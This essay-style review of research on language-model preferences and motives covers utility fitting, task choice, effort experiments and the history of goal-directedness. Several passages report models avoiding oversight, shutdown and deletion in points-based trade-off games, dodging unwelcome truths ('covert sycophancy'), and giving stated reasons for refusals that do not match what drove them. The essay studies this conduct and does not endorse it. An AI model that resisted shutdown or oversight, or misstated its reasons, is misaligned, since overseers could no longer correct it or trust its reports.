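In *Utility Engineering* (February 2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues used forced choice on a much larger scale than earlier work, which had mostly studied narrow decisions such as dividing a budget. They wrote 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They usually asked a model each question ten times and showed every pair in both orders. They then fitted a number, called a utility, to each event. A higher utility predicts that the model will choose the event more often. Their method resembles Bradley–Terry, except that it also estimates how much each event's utility varies from one answer to the next.

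In the largest models, cycles appeared in fewer than 1 per cent of sets of three options. The fitted utilities also predicted choices that the researchers had left out of the fitting, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models. Larger models were also more consistent about gambles. For example, their utility for a 50 per cent chance of $100 was closer to the average of their utilities for $100 and for nothing. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

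Mazeika and colleagues also examined position bias. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option was A. At $10,000 it took the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it took the car in both orders. They concluded that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference when it has to choose. The results at the other amounts make this convincing for GPT-4o, since a model that ignored the options would have answered "A" at every amount. Across many models, counting such answers as ties also made the fitted utilities predict held-out choices better. This does not show that every position bias is a sign of indifference, because a weak model that answers "A" to everything may not have compared the options.

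Some of the rankings were disturbing. The researchers fitted a curve to the utility of saving different numbers of lives in each country, then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, roughly ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life, although its answer to a direct question may be that it has no such preference. The curves are logarithmic, so a moderate gap in utility becomes a large ratio of lives. GPT-4o was also choosing between sentences about lives, and no one's life depended on its answers.

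Goldstein and Levinstein worried that a model's apparent goals change with the phrasing of a prompt. Mazeika and colleagues checked for this in two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The models' rankings stayed much the same across seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels for the options, and after long stretches of unrelated computer code. These changes all left the question and the options themselves the same. Later studies also changed the setting, and their results were less reassuring.

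### Choosing a task and then doing it

Because a language model can write a poem or sort a list but can't own a parrot, Wang and colleagues asked their twenty models to choose between tasks and then start on the one they picked. The models ranged from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The first experiment, on tedium, is relevant to the 2022 claim that machines do not get bored. Each choice offered a shorter version of a job and a longer one with exactly twice the work. Three jobs were dull: converting temperatures, putting words in alphabetical order and writing numbers as Roman numerals. The other three were creative: writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms. For most jobs, the choices ranged from 5 versus 10 items to 80 versus 160, and each model made 900 choices.

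A model that only disliked writing at length would favour the shorter version of both dull and creative jobs, so the researchers compared the two kinds at equal output lengths. Most models still showed the aversion to dull work. The gap between dull and creative jobs was larger in more capable models, as measured by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several benchmarks. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, the correlation between capability and the gap was *r* = 0.83, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. Among the nine that never do, it was 0.58, which could be chance with so few models.

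A tendency to avoid errors would produce the same pattern as boredom, because the three dull jobs have right and wrong answers and the three creative ones do not. The prompt also told models not to show any working, so a longer list of conversions meant more chances to make a mistake. Adding a dull job that cannot go wrong, such as copying out a word many times, would help to separate the two explanations.

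The second experiment used 200 questions. The researchers took 180 from the website Quora, in nine categories, and based the other 20 on the models' own writing. They first let the models write about any topic. Of the 400 resulting essays, a language model labelled 336 "contemplative", and memory and attention were the most common themes. The researchers then used another prompt to turn such essays into casually worded questions that might have produced them. An essay on fungi, for example, became a question about what makes fungi so special. The researchers called these "leisure" questions because they lead to the kind of writing that models do when nobody sets them a task.

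Nearly every model ranked the leisure questions first, often by hundreds of Elo points. Requests to explain a concept or fix a problem came next, while all twenty models gave low scores to requests for product recommendations and ethical judgements. The gap between a model's best and worst categories was typically over 600 points, so it would pick the best over the worst about 97 per cent of the time.

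Wang and colleagues find this surprising, because companies train models to be useful and answering these questions is less useful than helping someone with a computer. But the leisure questions were also the only ones written by software instead of people, and their answers are texts that models were already likely to produce. Models may be picking the question whose answer they can most readily produce. That would still be a preference on the choice account, but "leisure" would be a misleading name for it.

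The researchers then looked at 514 questions in more detail. Each model labelled the questions for fifteen features, including whether an honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. With the other features held constant, a high score on that feature lowered a question's rating by 310 points, so a model would pick it over an otherwise similar question with a low score only about one time in seven. Explicit obscenity lowered the rating by 463 points and a high risk of harm lowered it by 120, while allowing a very helpful answer raised it by 204.

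The researchers call the avoidance of unwelcome truths "covert sycophancy". They think training has stopped models from openly flattering people, but not from avoiding what people would rather not hear. The avoidance is well supported, since all twenty models showed it, but the explanation is less certain. Models may instead be tactful or lack information, like a doctor who would rather explain how vaccines work than tell a stranger that his marriage is over. The labels for which questions had unwelcome answers are also rough, because models agreed on them only moderately.

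In the third experiment, the models chose between pieces of professional work from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark with tasks from 44 occupations. They tended to favour professional, scientific and technical work and to avoid real estate. They agreed less than they had about the questions, with a typical rank correlation between two models of 0.53 for sectors of the economy, compared with 0.79 for categories of question. The researchers cut off each answer after 300 tokens to save money, without telling the models before they chose.

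### Do more capable models contradict themselves less?

On the Quora questions, more capable models produced fewer cycles (*r* = −0.67), much as Mazeika and colleagues had found with stated preferences. The trend is clear, but capability accounts for less than half of the variation between models.

Position bias explains part of it. Wang and colleagues subtracted the bias when they calculated Elo scores but not when they counted cycles. They also put the options in random order, so a model that always picked the first one would have produced about as many cycles as a model choosing at random. When they left out the six models with the strongest bias on these questions, the correlation weakened to −0.60. On the professional tasks, leaving out the seven most biased models weakened it to −0.25, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

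They prefer the figures for all twenty models because they consider circular choices incoherent whatever the cause. This is reasonable for someone deciding whether to rely on a model's choices, but less so for someone asking whether the model has a ranking of tasks. If Mazeika and colleagues are right about GPT-4o, always picking the first option can indicate indifference. A model that was indifferent between three tasks and broke every tie by position would then produce many cycles even though its preferences were consistent.

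The strength of the preferences is better evidence for the trend. Wang and colleagues subtracted position bias, then measured how far the predicted choices were from 50–50. More capable models tended to be further from it on both the questions (*r* = 0.51) and the professional tasks (*r* = 0.55), so they do seem to discriminate more between tasks. The evidence that their preferences are also less circular is good for short questions but weak for long job descriptions.

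The study lacks two comparisons, which limits what it can show. The researchers had no access to base models, the networks before the training that turns them into assistants. They argue that many of the preferences are "emergent", meaning that the goals of training do not easily explain them, but they could not check which preferences existed before the assistant training. They also did not give people the same choices. People may share some of the models' preferences, since many would rather talk about fungi than recommend a vacuum cleaner. It is also unclear whether the models contradict themselves more or less than a person would after 900 such choices.

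### When the setting changes

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied choices under uncertainty. They described medical cases to DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and two versions of GPT-5, one that reasoned at length and one that reasoned very little. Each model estimated the probability that a patient had a certain condition and, separately, chose to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision.

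These answers imply how heavily the model weights each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the patient is ill. Diagnosing the illness has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) times the loss from a false alarm, and ruling it out has an expected loss of *p* times the loss from a missed case. Leaving deferral aside, a model that treats a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm should diagnose the illness whenever *p* is above 20 per cent. The researchers worked backwards from each model's choices to the losses that fitted them best.

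Those costs matched between 61 and 82 per cent of a model's choices. Random guessing among three options would match about a third, so the choices were somewhat consistent. But in some conditions the models almost always deferred, and it is easy to find costs that fit a constant answer. The costs that models gave when asked to describe their own priorities matched only 24 to 60 per cent of choices, so these descriptions are a poor guide to the trade-offs the models make.

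Yamin and colleagues then added one number to the prompt, the probability that the same model had given for the same case in a separate conversation. The model could have worked this out itself, but adding it changed the implied costs. The models deferred less, as if they now put a higher cost on deferring. Their choices also became more consistent, and between 85 and 100 per cent matched the new costs. So a model can be highly consistent within one prompt and act on different priorities in another. A researcher who used only one of the two prompts would have had no reason to suspect this.

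The researchers also used the fitted costs to predict how much a changed prompt would improve each model's decisions. When the new prompt supplied the correct probabilities, the predictions had a weak negative correlation with the actual improvements (*r* = −0.26), apparently because the added number also changed the models' priorities. The predictions were better when the prompt specified the costs to use (*r* = 0.56). The models usually moved towards those costs, but many stopped short or went too far, and some moved the wrong way.

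Economists have found even larger shifts. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve discussion paper, tested models on the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum of money to give another. In this version the giver keeps everything if the other player refuses, so a selfish player should offer nothing. Most models offered close to half, whatever the size of the sum. When the researchers described the same payoffs as a currency trader offering a buyer a discount, the offers moved towards zero.

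The model's role also mattered. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended giving away about 1 per cent when it was advising the player, but gave away about 44 per cent when it was told to be the player in the same game. Telling models to answer as a particular person, such as a secretary from Dallas, made less difference. The choice of person explained less than 6 per cent of the variation in each model's answers, except for Google's Gemma 3, where it explained about two thirds.

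These shifts can be consistent. A generous person might share a windfall with a stranger but refuse to give a bank a discount, or advise a client to keep money that she would have shared if it were hers. The payoffs are the same in each case, but she may care about more than payoffs. Shah's point about redescribing options applies here.

Cook and colleagues also gave the models a job-search task, where their mistakes are harder to excuse. They told each model to maximise the lifetime income of an unemployed worker who receives a daily benefit and, each day, an offer of a permanent job at a stated wage. A model following that instruction should never accept a wage below the benefit, but nearly every model sometimes did. Larger models generally made this mistake less often, although the versions of Microsoft's Phi 4 with extra training in reasoning did worse than the ordinary version. The researchers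 used only models that anyone can download, most of them small, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems.

Other apparent reversals are weaker evidence. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models about general principles and then about particular situations, and found that small changes in the situation often reversed the choice. For example, they asked whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then whether a self-driving car should swerve to avoid five pedestrians if it would hit one other person. In another version, the car would hit two. A model that changed its answer between the two versions would not be inconsistent, because swerving takes an extra life in the second. Wang and colleagues also object that the answers had no consequences, so the experiment compared two kinds of stated preference.

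In a small experiment, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each chose among twelve tasks, from designing a deep-sea creature to helping with a biological weapon, either by replying freely or by filling in a fixed format. The format did not change whether a task scored above or below doing nothing, but it often changed by how much. When the options were sequences of two tasks, their scores roughly followed the sum of the two separate scores. Oddly, Haiku rated doing nothing below many of the single tasks but above sequences of those same tasks. This may not be a sign of the tedium that Wang and colleagues found, because the models never had to do any of the tasks.

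The experiments suggest that many models, especially larger ones, have consistent preferences within a fixed setting. When the format changes, the direction of a strong preference, such as avoiding harmful work, seems to stay the same. However, its strength often changes, and so do finer trade-offs, such as how much worse a missed illness is than a false alarm. Anyone who reports a model's preference therefore needs to report the setting too.

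### Would a capable agent have to be consistent?

Some AI researchers have argued that inconsistency will disappear as systems become more capable, because inconsistent agents lose money. Suppose an agent with an apple prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana and an apple to a carrot. A trader offers it a banana for the apple and a penny, then a carrot for the banana and a penny, then the original apple for the carrot and a penny. The agent accepts each trade and ends up with the same apple and three pence less. The trader can then repeat the cycle, which philosophers call a money pump.

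The full argument rests on the von Neumann–Morgenstern expected utility theorem, which applies to any agent whose preferences satisfy four conditions. The agent must be able to compare any two options (completeness). Its preferences must not form cycles (transitivity). If it prefers one option to another, mixing the same chance of a third outcome into both must not change that preference (independence). If it ranks A above B and B above C, it must prefer getting A with a small enough risk of C to getting B for certain (continuity). Supporters argue that a money pump can exploit any agent that breaks one of these conditions, that developers will train exploitable behaviour out of capable systems, and that we can therefore predict how such systems will act.

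In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales rejects all three claims. He first points out that nobody has found a money pump for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid any risk of a disaster, however tiny. This may be unwise, but it is not a guaranteed loss, since the penny buys a little safety.

His second objection is that avoiding every money pump may not be worth the effort. Companies face fierce competition, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z and two prefer Z to X, so the board's preferences form a cycle even though each director's are consistent. A money pump does harm only if somebody knows about the cycle, wants to exploit it and has the right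 goods to trade, and swindlers usually find it easier to lie. Perfect consistency also takes computation and training effort that developers could use for other things, such as making the system harder to deceive.

His third objection, which he shares with Shah, is that the prediction would be empty even if the rest of the argument worked, because any behaviour fits some utility function. Even the agent with the fruit may value a banana at noon, a carrot at one o'clock and an apple at two. The claim that capable systems maximise expected utility is informative only if we already know something about what they value.

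Bales does accept a weaker claim connecting consistency with capability, that competition and training will push systems towards consistency, mostly in situations that they often meet and where inconsistency puts them at a disadvantage. The trend that Wang and colleagues found fits this claim but does not confirm it. Exploitation is an unlikely reason for the decline in cycles, because nobody runs a money pump on a chatbot's preferences among Quora questions. Cycles may instead decline because more capable models process both options more thoroughly.

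The fact that a model's priorities change with the prompt does not show that AGI is far off. Bales cites evidence that people break the conditions of expected utility theory in various ways, while many animals come close to satisfying them. One possible reason is that a creature that notices more about its options has more ways to rank them inconsistently. If people are generally intelligent, general intelligence does not require perfect consistency, and the remaining inconsistency in today's models does not measure how far they are from it.

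### What a consistent ranking leaves open

A system can choose consistently without having anything that most people would call a preference. A program that always picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet will never produce a cycle. The program has a preference according to the choice account, but nobody would expect it to work harder to get options that come earlier in the alphabet.

A consistent ranking may also reflect a role the model was asked to play rather than the model's own preferences. Mazeika and colleagues had one model, Llama 3.3 70B, answer as various American politicians. Its rankings as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez were almost identical (a correlation of 0.98), but its rankings as Sanders and as Donald Trump were only weakly correlated (0.13).

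In the larger models, Mazeika and colleagues could estimate the utility of an event from the network's activity while it processed a description of the event. These estimates predicted the model's choices almost as well as utilities fitted to the choices themselves. This rules out the idea that the ranking exists only in the researchers' statistics, but it does not show that the activity causes the choices.

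The larger models therefore do make consistent choices, at least while the setting stays the same. The evidence that these choices matter to the models is much weaker, because a model that picks a task about metaphors over one about Roman numerals 80 per cent of the time may work equally hard at both.

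## Testing whether a preferred outcome changes behaviour

The choice experiments described so far measured rankings rather than motives, because no model had to work for the option it picked. A motive is a disposition to act in ways that bring an outcome about, which is roughly how Jebari and Lundborg define a desire. A wine critic can rank two hundred bottles without trying to buy any. Her ranking predicts what she will say about any two of the wines, but not what she would do to get either.

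Researchers can test whether a system's preferences motivate it by making an outcome depend on how well it does a task. They first find out how the system ranks a set of outcomes. They then give it the same task twice, changing only the outcome promised for doing well, which is one it ranks high in one case and low in the other. Judges compare the two pieces of work without knowing which promise went with which. If the preferences motivate the system, the judges should prefer the work done for the higher-ranked outcome more than half the time. The researchers also need a control, such as telling the system to try harder, to check that the quality of its work can change, because equal results mean little if it can't.

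### Working for a preferred outcome

The fullest test of this kind is Zhou and Ackerman's *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, from June 2026. Seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, each chose between pairs of outcomes of four kinds: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and enacting different policies. Rankings fitted to some of the choices predicted 94.4 per cent of those held back. The rankings were also sensible, almost always placing saving more members of a group above saving fewer.

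The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated passages from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Entries were paired so that one was written for an outcome in the top third of that model's ranking and the other for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other models judged each pair in both orders, without seeing the outcomes. They compared 8,400 pairs and called more than half ties.

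Excluding ties, entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. The controls, however, changed the quality of the work.

| Comparison | Wins for the first of the two | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
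| Exhortation to do well against no exhortation | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Exhortation raised Elo scores by about 208 points, while a preferred outcome raised them by about 8, with an interval reaching no higher than 25. Exhortation also added about 17 words to an essay and 66 to an incident report, while a preferred outcome added fewer than two words to either.

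Zhou and Ackerman checked several other explanations. If the outcomes had been too similar to matter, pairs further apart in the ranking should have shown a larger effect. The tenth of pairs with the widest gaps did have the highest win rate, 57.3 per cent, but the rate did not rise steadily with the gap and the overall trend was not significant. Exhorting the models improved their work, so they had not already been doing their best. Adding a preferred outcome to the same prompt, without the exhortation, brought no improvement. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference. The models solved 57.7 per cent of a set of programming problems for a preferred outcome, 59.5 per cent for a less preferred one and 57.3 per cent for none.

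The result for harmful outcomes is harder to interpret. Models wrote worse when a win would fund something harmful, as they would if they were motivated to prevent harm. But the researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, rather than taking them from the models' own rankings. A low rank alone did not have the same effect. Several models put a total national ban on abortion among their three least favoured policies, yet a wider gap between two policies did not make the entry for the preferred one more likely to win. The drop in quality may therefore be a trained reaction to harmful text that would occur even if worse writing could not prevent the harm.

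### Advice, refusals and performance

Rankings may affect some kinds of behaviour and not others. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which evaluates AI systems, in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* They had five leading models, which they did not name, rank 72 possible donation recipients. In separate conversations, they then asked the models for advice and gave them tasks whose success would benefit one of the recipients.

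When a user asked which of two recipients to give to, the order implied by the model's answers closely matched its own ranking, with a rank correlation of between 0.94 and 0.98. This is weak evidence of a motive, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are nearly the same question, and a model could answer both from the same learned impression of which causes are worthy. The finding still matters because users may receive advice that reflects a ranking they don't know about.

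The models also refused to give advice more often when the question involved recipients they ranked low. The correlation between rank and refusals ranged from 0.57 to 0.83. Three of the models also gave different reasons for refusing, depending on the recipients. When they refused to choose among their most favoured recipients, they called the choice a personal decision at least 96 per cent of the time. For their least favoured recipients, they did so 51 to 61 per cent of the time and appealed to neutrality more often. A model's stated reason for refusing may therefore be a poor guide to what made it refuse.

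Preferences were much less evident in the models' performance. Slama and colleagues asked the models yes-or-no questions about a passage, telling them that correct answers would help a user win money for a particular recipient. Two models were more accurate when they ranked the recipient high, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no relationship. The effects were tiny. For the model with the strongest correlation, accuracy rose from 88.9 per cent for the least favoured recipients to 89.5 per cent for the most favoured.

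No effect appeared when the models worked as agents on research tasks and hacking challenges, but this part of the study could have missed a small one. It compared only each model's five most and five least favoured recipients, which gave 1,325 runs per group for the research tasks. At that sample size, chance can easily produce a gap of one or two percentage points, which is larger than the effect on the reading questions.

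In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) reach a more positive conclusion. They asked five older models, including GPT-4o, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks. The models tended to choose the tasks they had rated higher, and their ratings correlated moderately (between 0.33 and 0.41) with the quality of their work, which another model judged.

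Ability could explain much of that correlation. Some of the tasks were ones a chatbot cannot do, such as physical actions, or cannot finish, such as counting to a billion. A model that rates these tasks low and then does them badly may only be predicting failure. Nahum and colleagues also compared the same task under different promises, which avoids this problem. Promising $1,000 for success had mixed effects on quality. Telling a model that the task was pointless reliably made its work worse, but one of these messages included the phrase "no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction to make less effort. Their results therefore fit those of Zhou and Ackerman better than their conclusion suggests, since models respond strongly to what a prompt implies about effort and much less reliably to a promised reward.

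The researchers also found that in four of the five models, the threat of losing money improved the work more than the promise of gaining it. People often show the same asymmetry, but a model could have learned from human writing that threats call for more careful answers.

### Giving something up

Another way to look for a motive is to make the system give up one thing to get another, and then increase how much it must give up. Biologists use such trade-offs to study animals, for example by testing how much cold an animal will bear to reach better food. *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?* (Brown and Birch, 2024) notes that such evidence has helped to change opinion about whether crabs and insects feel pain. It also reports the objection that the tiny nematode worm *C. elegans* makes simple trade-offs too.

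In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) turned the method into a text game. The model is told to get as many points as possible, then chooses 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many. In one version, choosing 3 also brings "a momentary feeling of pain", whose intensity the researchers varied from 1 to 10. All nine models always chose 3 when there was no penalty. As the pain increased, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ switched from mostly taking the points to mostly avoiding the pain. Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided the pain at every level.

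No model had any reason to expect pain, and human writing is full of people avoiding it. Keeling and colleagues conclude only that some models may have a detailed picture of how pain and pleasure motivate behaviour. A novelist needs such a picture to write about a character in pain, but can write the scene without being in pain herself. Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, add that a model might simply react to the word "pain", and they looked inside one model to see what drove its choices.

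Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, replaced pain with costs that an AI system could actually face: less computing power, loss of recent capabilities, human oversight, shutdown and deletion. A sixth scenario offered free time for choosing 2. They tested eight models 50 times at each of eleven levels, from 0 to 10, and fitted a curve to the choices:

P(taking 3 points) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β₀ + β₁*x*)))

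Here *x* is the level of the penalty, and β₁ is negative if a higher penalty makes the model less likely to take the points. The switch point is *x* = −β₀/β₁, where the model has a 50 per cent chance of taking the points. For GPT-4o, with loss of capabilities as the penalty, β₁ was −0.73 and the switch point was 6.3. The curve therefore predicts that GPT-4o takes the points about 92 per cent of the time at level 3 and 12 per cent of the time at level 9.

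Only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario met the researchers' standard for a coherent preference, which required a large and orderly change as the penalty rose. Another 17 showed a weaker or less orderly change, and 26 showed no trade-off. Three of the five coherent cases involved deletion. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up the extra point at any chance of deletion, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so only once the chance reached 50 per cent.

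The count of five may be too low. A case counted only if the share of choices moved in one direction at every step, and with 50 trials at each level, chance alone can produce a small reversal. GPT-4o's response to losing capabilities did not count, although its choices changed by 90 percentage points across the range. However, the only smooth and gradual case, Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to losing capabilities, came from a flawed prompt. As printed in the paper, the prompt's scale runs from no "shutdown time" to the longest shutdown imaginable, so it is unclear whether the model was responding to the loss of capabilities or to shutdown.

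The models behind the 26 flat results may still have had preferences. The researchers had told them to maximise points, so a model that always takes three points may just be following that instruction. It might dislike being switched off but put the instruction first. A trade-off test can reveal only preferences strong enough to outweigh the assigned goal.

Mikaelson and colleagues also tested whether models avoid shutdown only because it would stop them from earning more points. They repeated the experiment but told the models that this was the final round, which should have removed that reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices hardly changed, and GPT-4o became more averse to oversight, so earning later points cannot be the whole explanation. GPT-5's response to losing capabilities was no longer statistically significant, which the researchers count in favour of that explanation. But β₁ moved only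 from −0.20 to −0.16, and the lost significance could be due to the smaller sample, since they ran 10 trials at each level instead of 50.

None of these consequences was real, because the researchers had no way to delete a commercial model or give it free time. The choices were therefore still stated preferences, even though each involved a trade-off.

### Rooms, letters and coins

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung gave models choices with at least one real consequence. They asked three Claude models what they would most like to talk about, then built a virtual space with four rooms of letters. One room held letters on the model's favourite topics, and the others held coding problems, repetitive tasks and hostile criticism. After a tour, the model could move between rooms and choose which letters to read, and it replied to every letter it opened.

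When the rooms were free, Claude Opus 4 took 42 per cent of its letters from the favourite room and Claude Sonnet 4 took 55 per cent, compared with the 25 per cent expected if a model read equally from each. Claude Sonnet 3.7 took 26 per cent, so its stated interests did not predict what it read. For the two newer models, this is better evidence than a promised donation, because the reading actually happened.

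The researchers then added coins. In one version, entering the favourite room cost 20 coins and entering the hostile room cost 2. In another, the favourite room paid 2 coins and the hostile room paid 20. Opus 4's share of letters from the favourite room fell to 36 per cent with the charges and 33 per cent with the payments, while Sonnet 4's fell to 28 and 25 per cent. When the rooms paid coins, Sonnet 3.7 spent most of its time going in and out of the hostile room, and collected an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes.

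Tagliabue and Dung argue that the two newer models still showed a strong preference, because a tenfold price difference might have driven their visits to the favourite room close to zero. This comparison is unconvincing because the models started the first version with 200 coins, and paying 20 once would have let them read all twenty letters in that room. The coins also bought nothing else, so a model had no clear reason to save or collect them. Sonnet 3.7 may only have treated a rising number as a score to maximise. The models also made mistakes about the rules, and Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty.

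In a second experiment, the researchers gave the same models and one other a wellbeing questionnaire designed for humans, scored from 42 to 294. Opus 4 averaged 178 with the ordinary instructions and 204 when it had to put its answers in a code block. Sonnet 3.7's score rose from 210 to 253 when it rated an unrelated dialogue first. Relying on what models say about themselves is therefore risky, because a change in a model's self-report may have nothing to do with how well its preferences have been met.

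### Why a preferred outcome might make no difference

The simplest explanation for Zhou and Ackerman's result is that the rankings reflect learned associations rather than motives. A model may have learned that people write more warmly about elephants than about cockroaches, and use this when someone asks which to save. It would then rank outcomes consistently and give matching advice, but would not be disposed to work for elephants. Slama and colleagues think such associations probably explain their own results.

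The models may also not have believed the promises. Few people would expect a sponsor to save a thousand lives because an essay won a competition, and a system with a real motive could reasonably ignore a prize it did not expect. Harmful outcomes did affect the models' behaviour, which is some evidence against this explanation, because those promises were no more believable. But a model trained to avoid contributing to harm might hold back even if it thought the harm unlikely.

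Training might also make a model's effort depend only on what the user asks for, since developers reward good answers to every request, whoever benefits. A model could then have preferences that don't affect how hard it works, just as a good surgeon may like some patients more than others but operates on all of them with equal care. The models did better when urged to try harder, so they were not at the limit of their ability, but this doesn't show that the offer of a prize could have changed their effort.

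Finally, the test may miss real motives. Zhou and Ackerman did not run the same competition with people. A translator may care much more about famine relief than about opera and still translate a page equally well for either. Economists have plenty of evidence that paying people can make them work harder, but those workers keep the money, whereas the prizes in this experiment all went to somebody else.

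### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better test would use rewards that researchers can deliver. Since Wang and colleagues found that models choose some tasks over others, the next task could be the reward. An agent would do a long series of short jobs, and software would check each one against a fixed standard. In half the runs, passing would lead to a task the model ranks high and failing to one it ranks low. In the other half, the rule would be reversed. The prompts for both halves would mention the same two tasks and set the same standard, so only a system with a preference about the next task would have a reason to work better when passing led to the higher-ranked one.

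The agent would see over many rounds that the software delivered the promised outcomes, and in some runs the researchers could program it not to. They could also compare versions of a model with more and less training in helpfulness, as Slama and colleagues suggest. People who had ranked the same tasks would also do the experiment. The four explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | Promises kept for many rounds | Less training in helpfulness | People |
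|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings are not motives | No effect | No effect | Better work for preferred tasks |
| Models disbelieve the promises | Effect grows as promises are kept | No effect until promises are kept | Better work for preferred tasks |
| Training fixes effort | No effect | Effect appears | Better work for preferred tasks |
| The test misses real motives | No effect | No effect | No effect |

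If a reward changed a model's behaviour, the model might still only be imitating a person who wants the reward. *Artificial Effort* (2026) uses a design that would help test this, varying both whether the model is offered pay for each correct answer and whether it is told to behave like a human. If the offer improved the model's work only when it was told to behave like a human, imitation would be the better explanation.

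To clarify the result for harmful outcomes, researchers could also reverse the rule and tell a model that a harmful project will receive money if the model's essay loses. A model trying to prevent the harm should write better than usual, while a model that only reacts to harmful text should still write worse.

The human comparison needs no access to a model's training and would be the easiest part to run. If people also did equally good work for outcomes they ranked high and low, a score of 51.2 per cent would be normal for someone with preferences, so it could not be evidence that the models lack them.

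## Testing whether a system pursues a goal

A model writing an essay for a prize can act on a preference only by writing better. An agent also decides what to do next at every step, so it might steer the whole run towards one outcome without putting extra effort into any single step.

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system organises its behaviour to bring about an outcome and adapts when the route or the outcome changes. For example, a highly goal-directed agent looking for sales figures will look elsewhere if the usual website is down, and will stop looking if nobody needs the figures any more.

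### Torpedoes, clocks and cars

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), a short paper they wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. The paper calls behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards a goal, meaning a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event.

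"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" acknowledges that its phrase "may be interpreted" is vague, and ties purpose to negative feedback to make it more precise. In negative feedback, the gap between a system's present state and its goal controls what the system does next. A target-seeking torpedo works like this, because signals from the target ship correct its course. A clock doesn't, because although people design it for a purpose, its hands aren't moving towards any final condition. A gun can also serve a purpose, but it can just as easily be fired at random.

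Feedback can also explain some failures. A machine that corrects its course too strongly will overshoot, then overshoot further the other way, and finally miss its target. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they lift a glass of water to their mouths. The patient spills the water, but the swings centre on the mouth, so an observer can still tell what the patient was trying to do.

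The philosopher Richard Taylor thought these definitions were far too broad. He pointed out in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (Taylor, 1950) that even a motionless object would show "behavior" if other things moved around it, since the definition covered any change relative to its surroundings. He also doubted that an observer could identify a machine's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes. Every process ends in some state, and nothing about the process marks that state as its goal.

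Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor in the same issue of the journal with *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They imagined a car chasing a man along a road to run him down, and asked what difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if machinery were steering instead of a driver. They were also willing to count a compass needle as purposeful, so they accepted much of the breadth that Taylor complained about.

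The car example is useful for thinking about safety, because the man needs to jump out of the way whoever is steering. It is less useful for judging how close AI is to general intelligence, since a torpedo and a thermostat also meet the standard. Taylor's point about identifying the goal also still holds despite the reply. The car might be chasing the man, his bright red hat or the spot where he is standing. Watching the chase for longer may not settle which, but the man could test it by throwing his hat to the left and running to the right. Later tests of goal-directedness similarly separate the possible goals and check which one the system follows.

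### The rat and the cancelled report

Psychologists who study animals use a stricter test, called outcome devaluation. In experiments published in 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food pellets. They then gave some of the rats pellets followed by an injection that caused nausea, so that these rats came to dislike the pellets. When these rats returned to the lever, they pressed it less than the rats that still liked the pellets.

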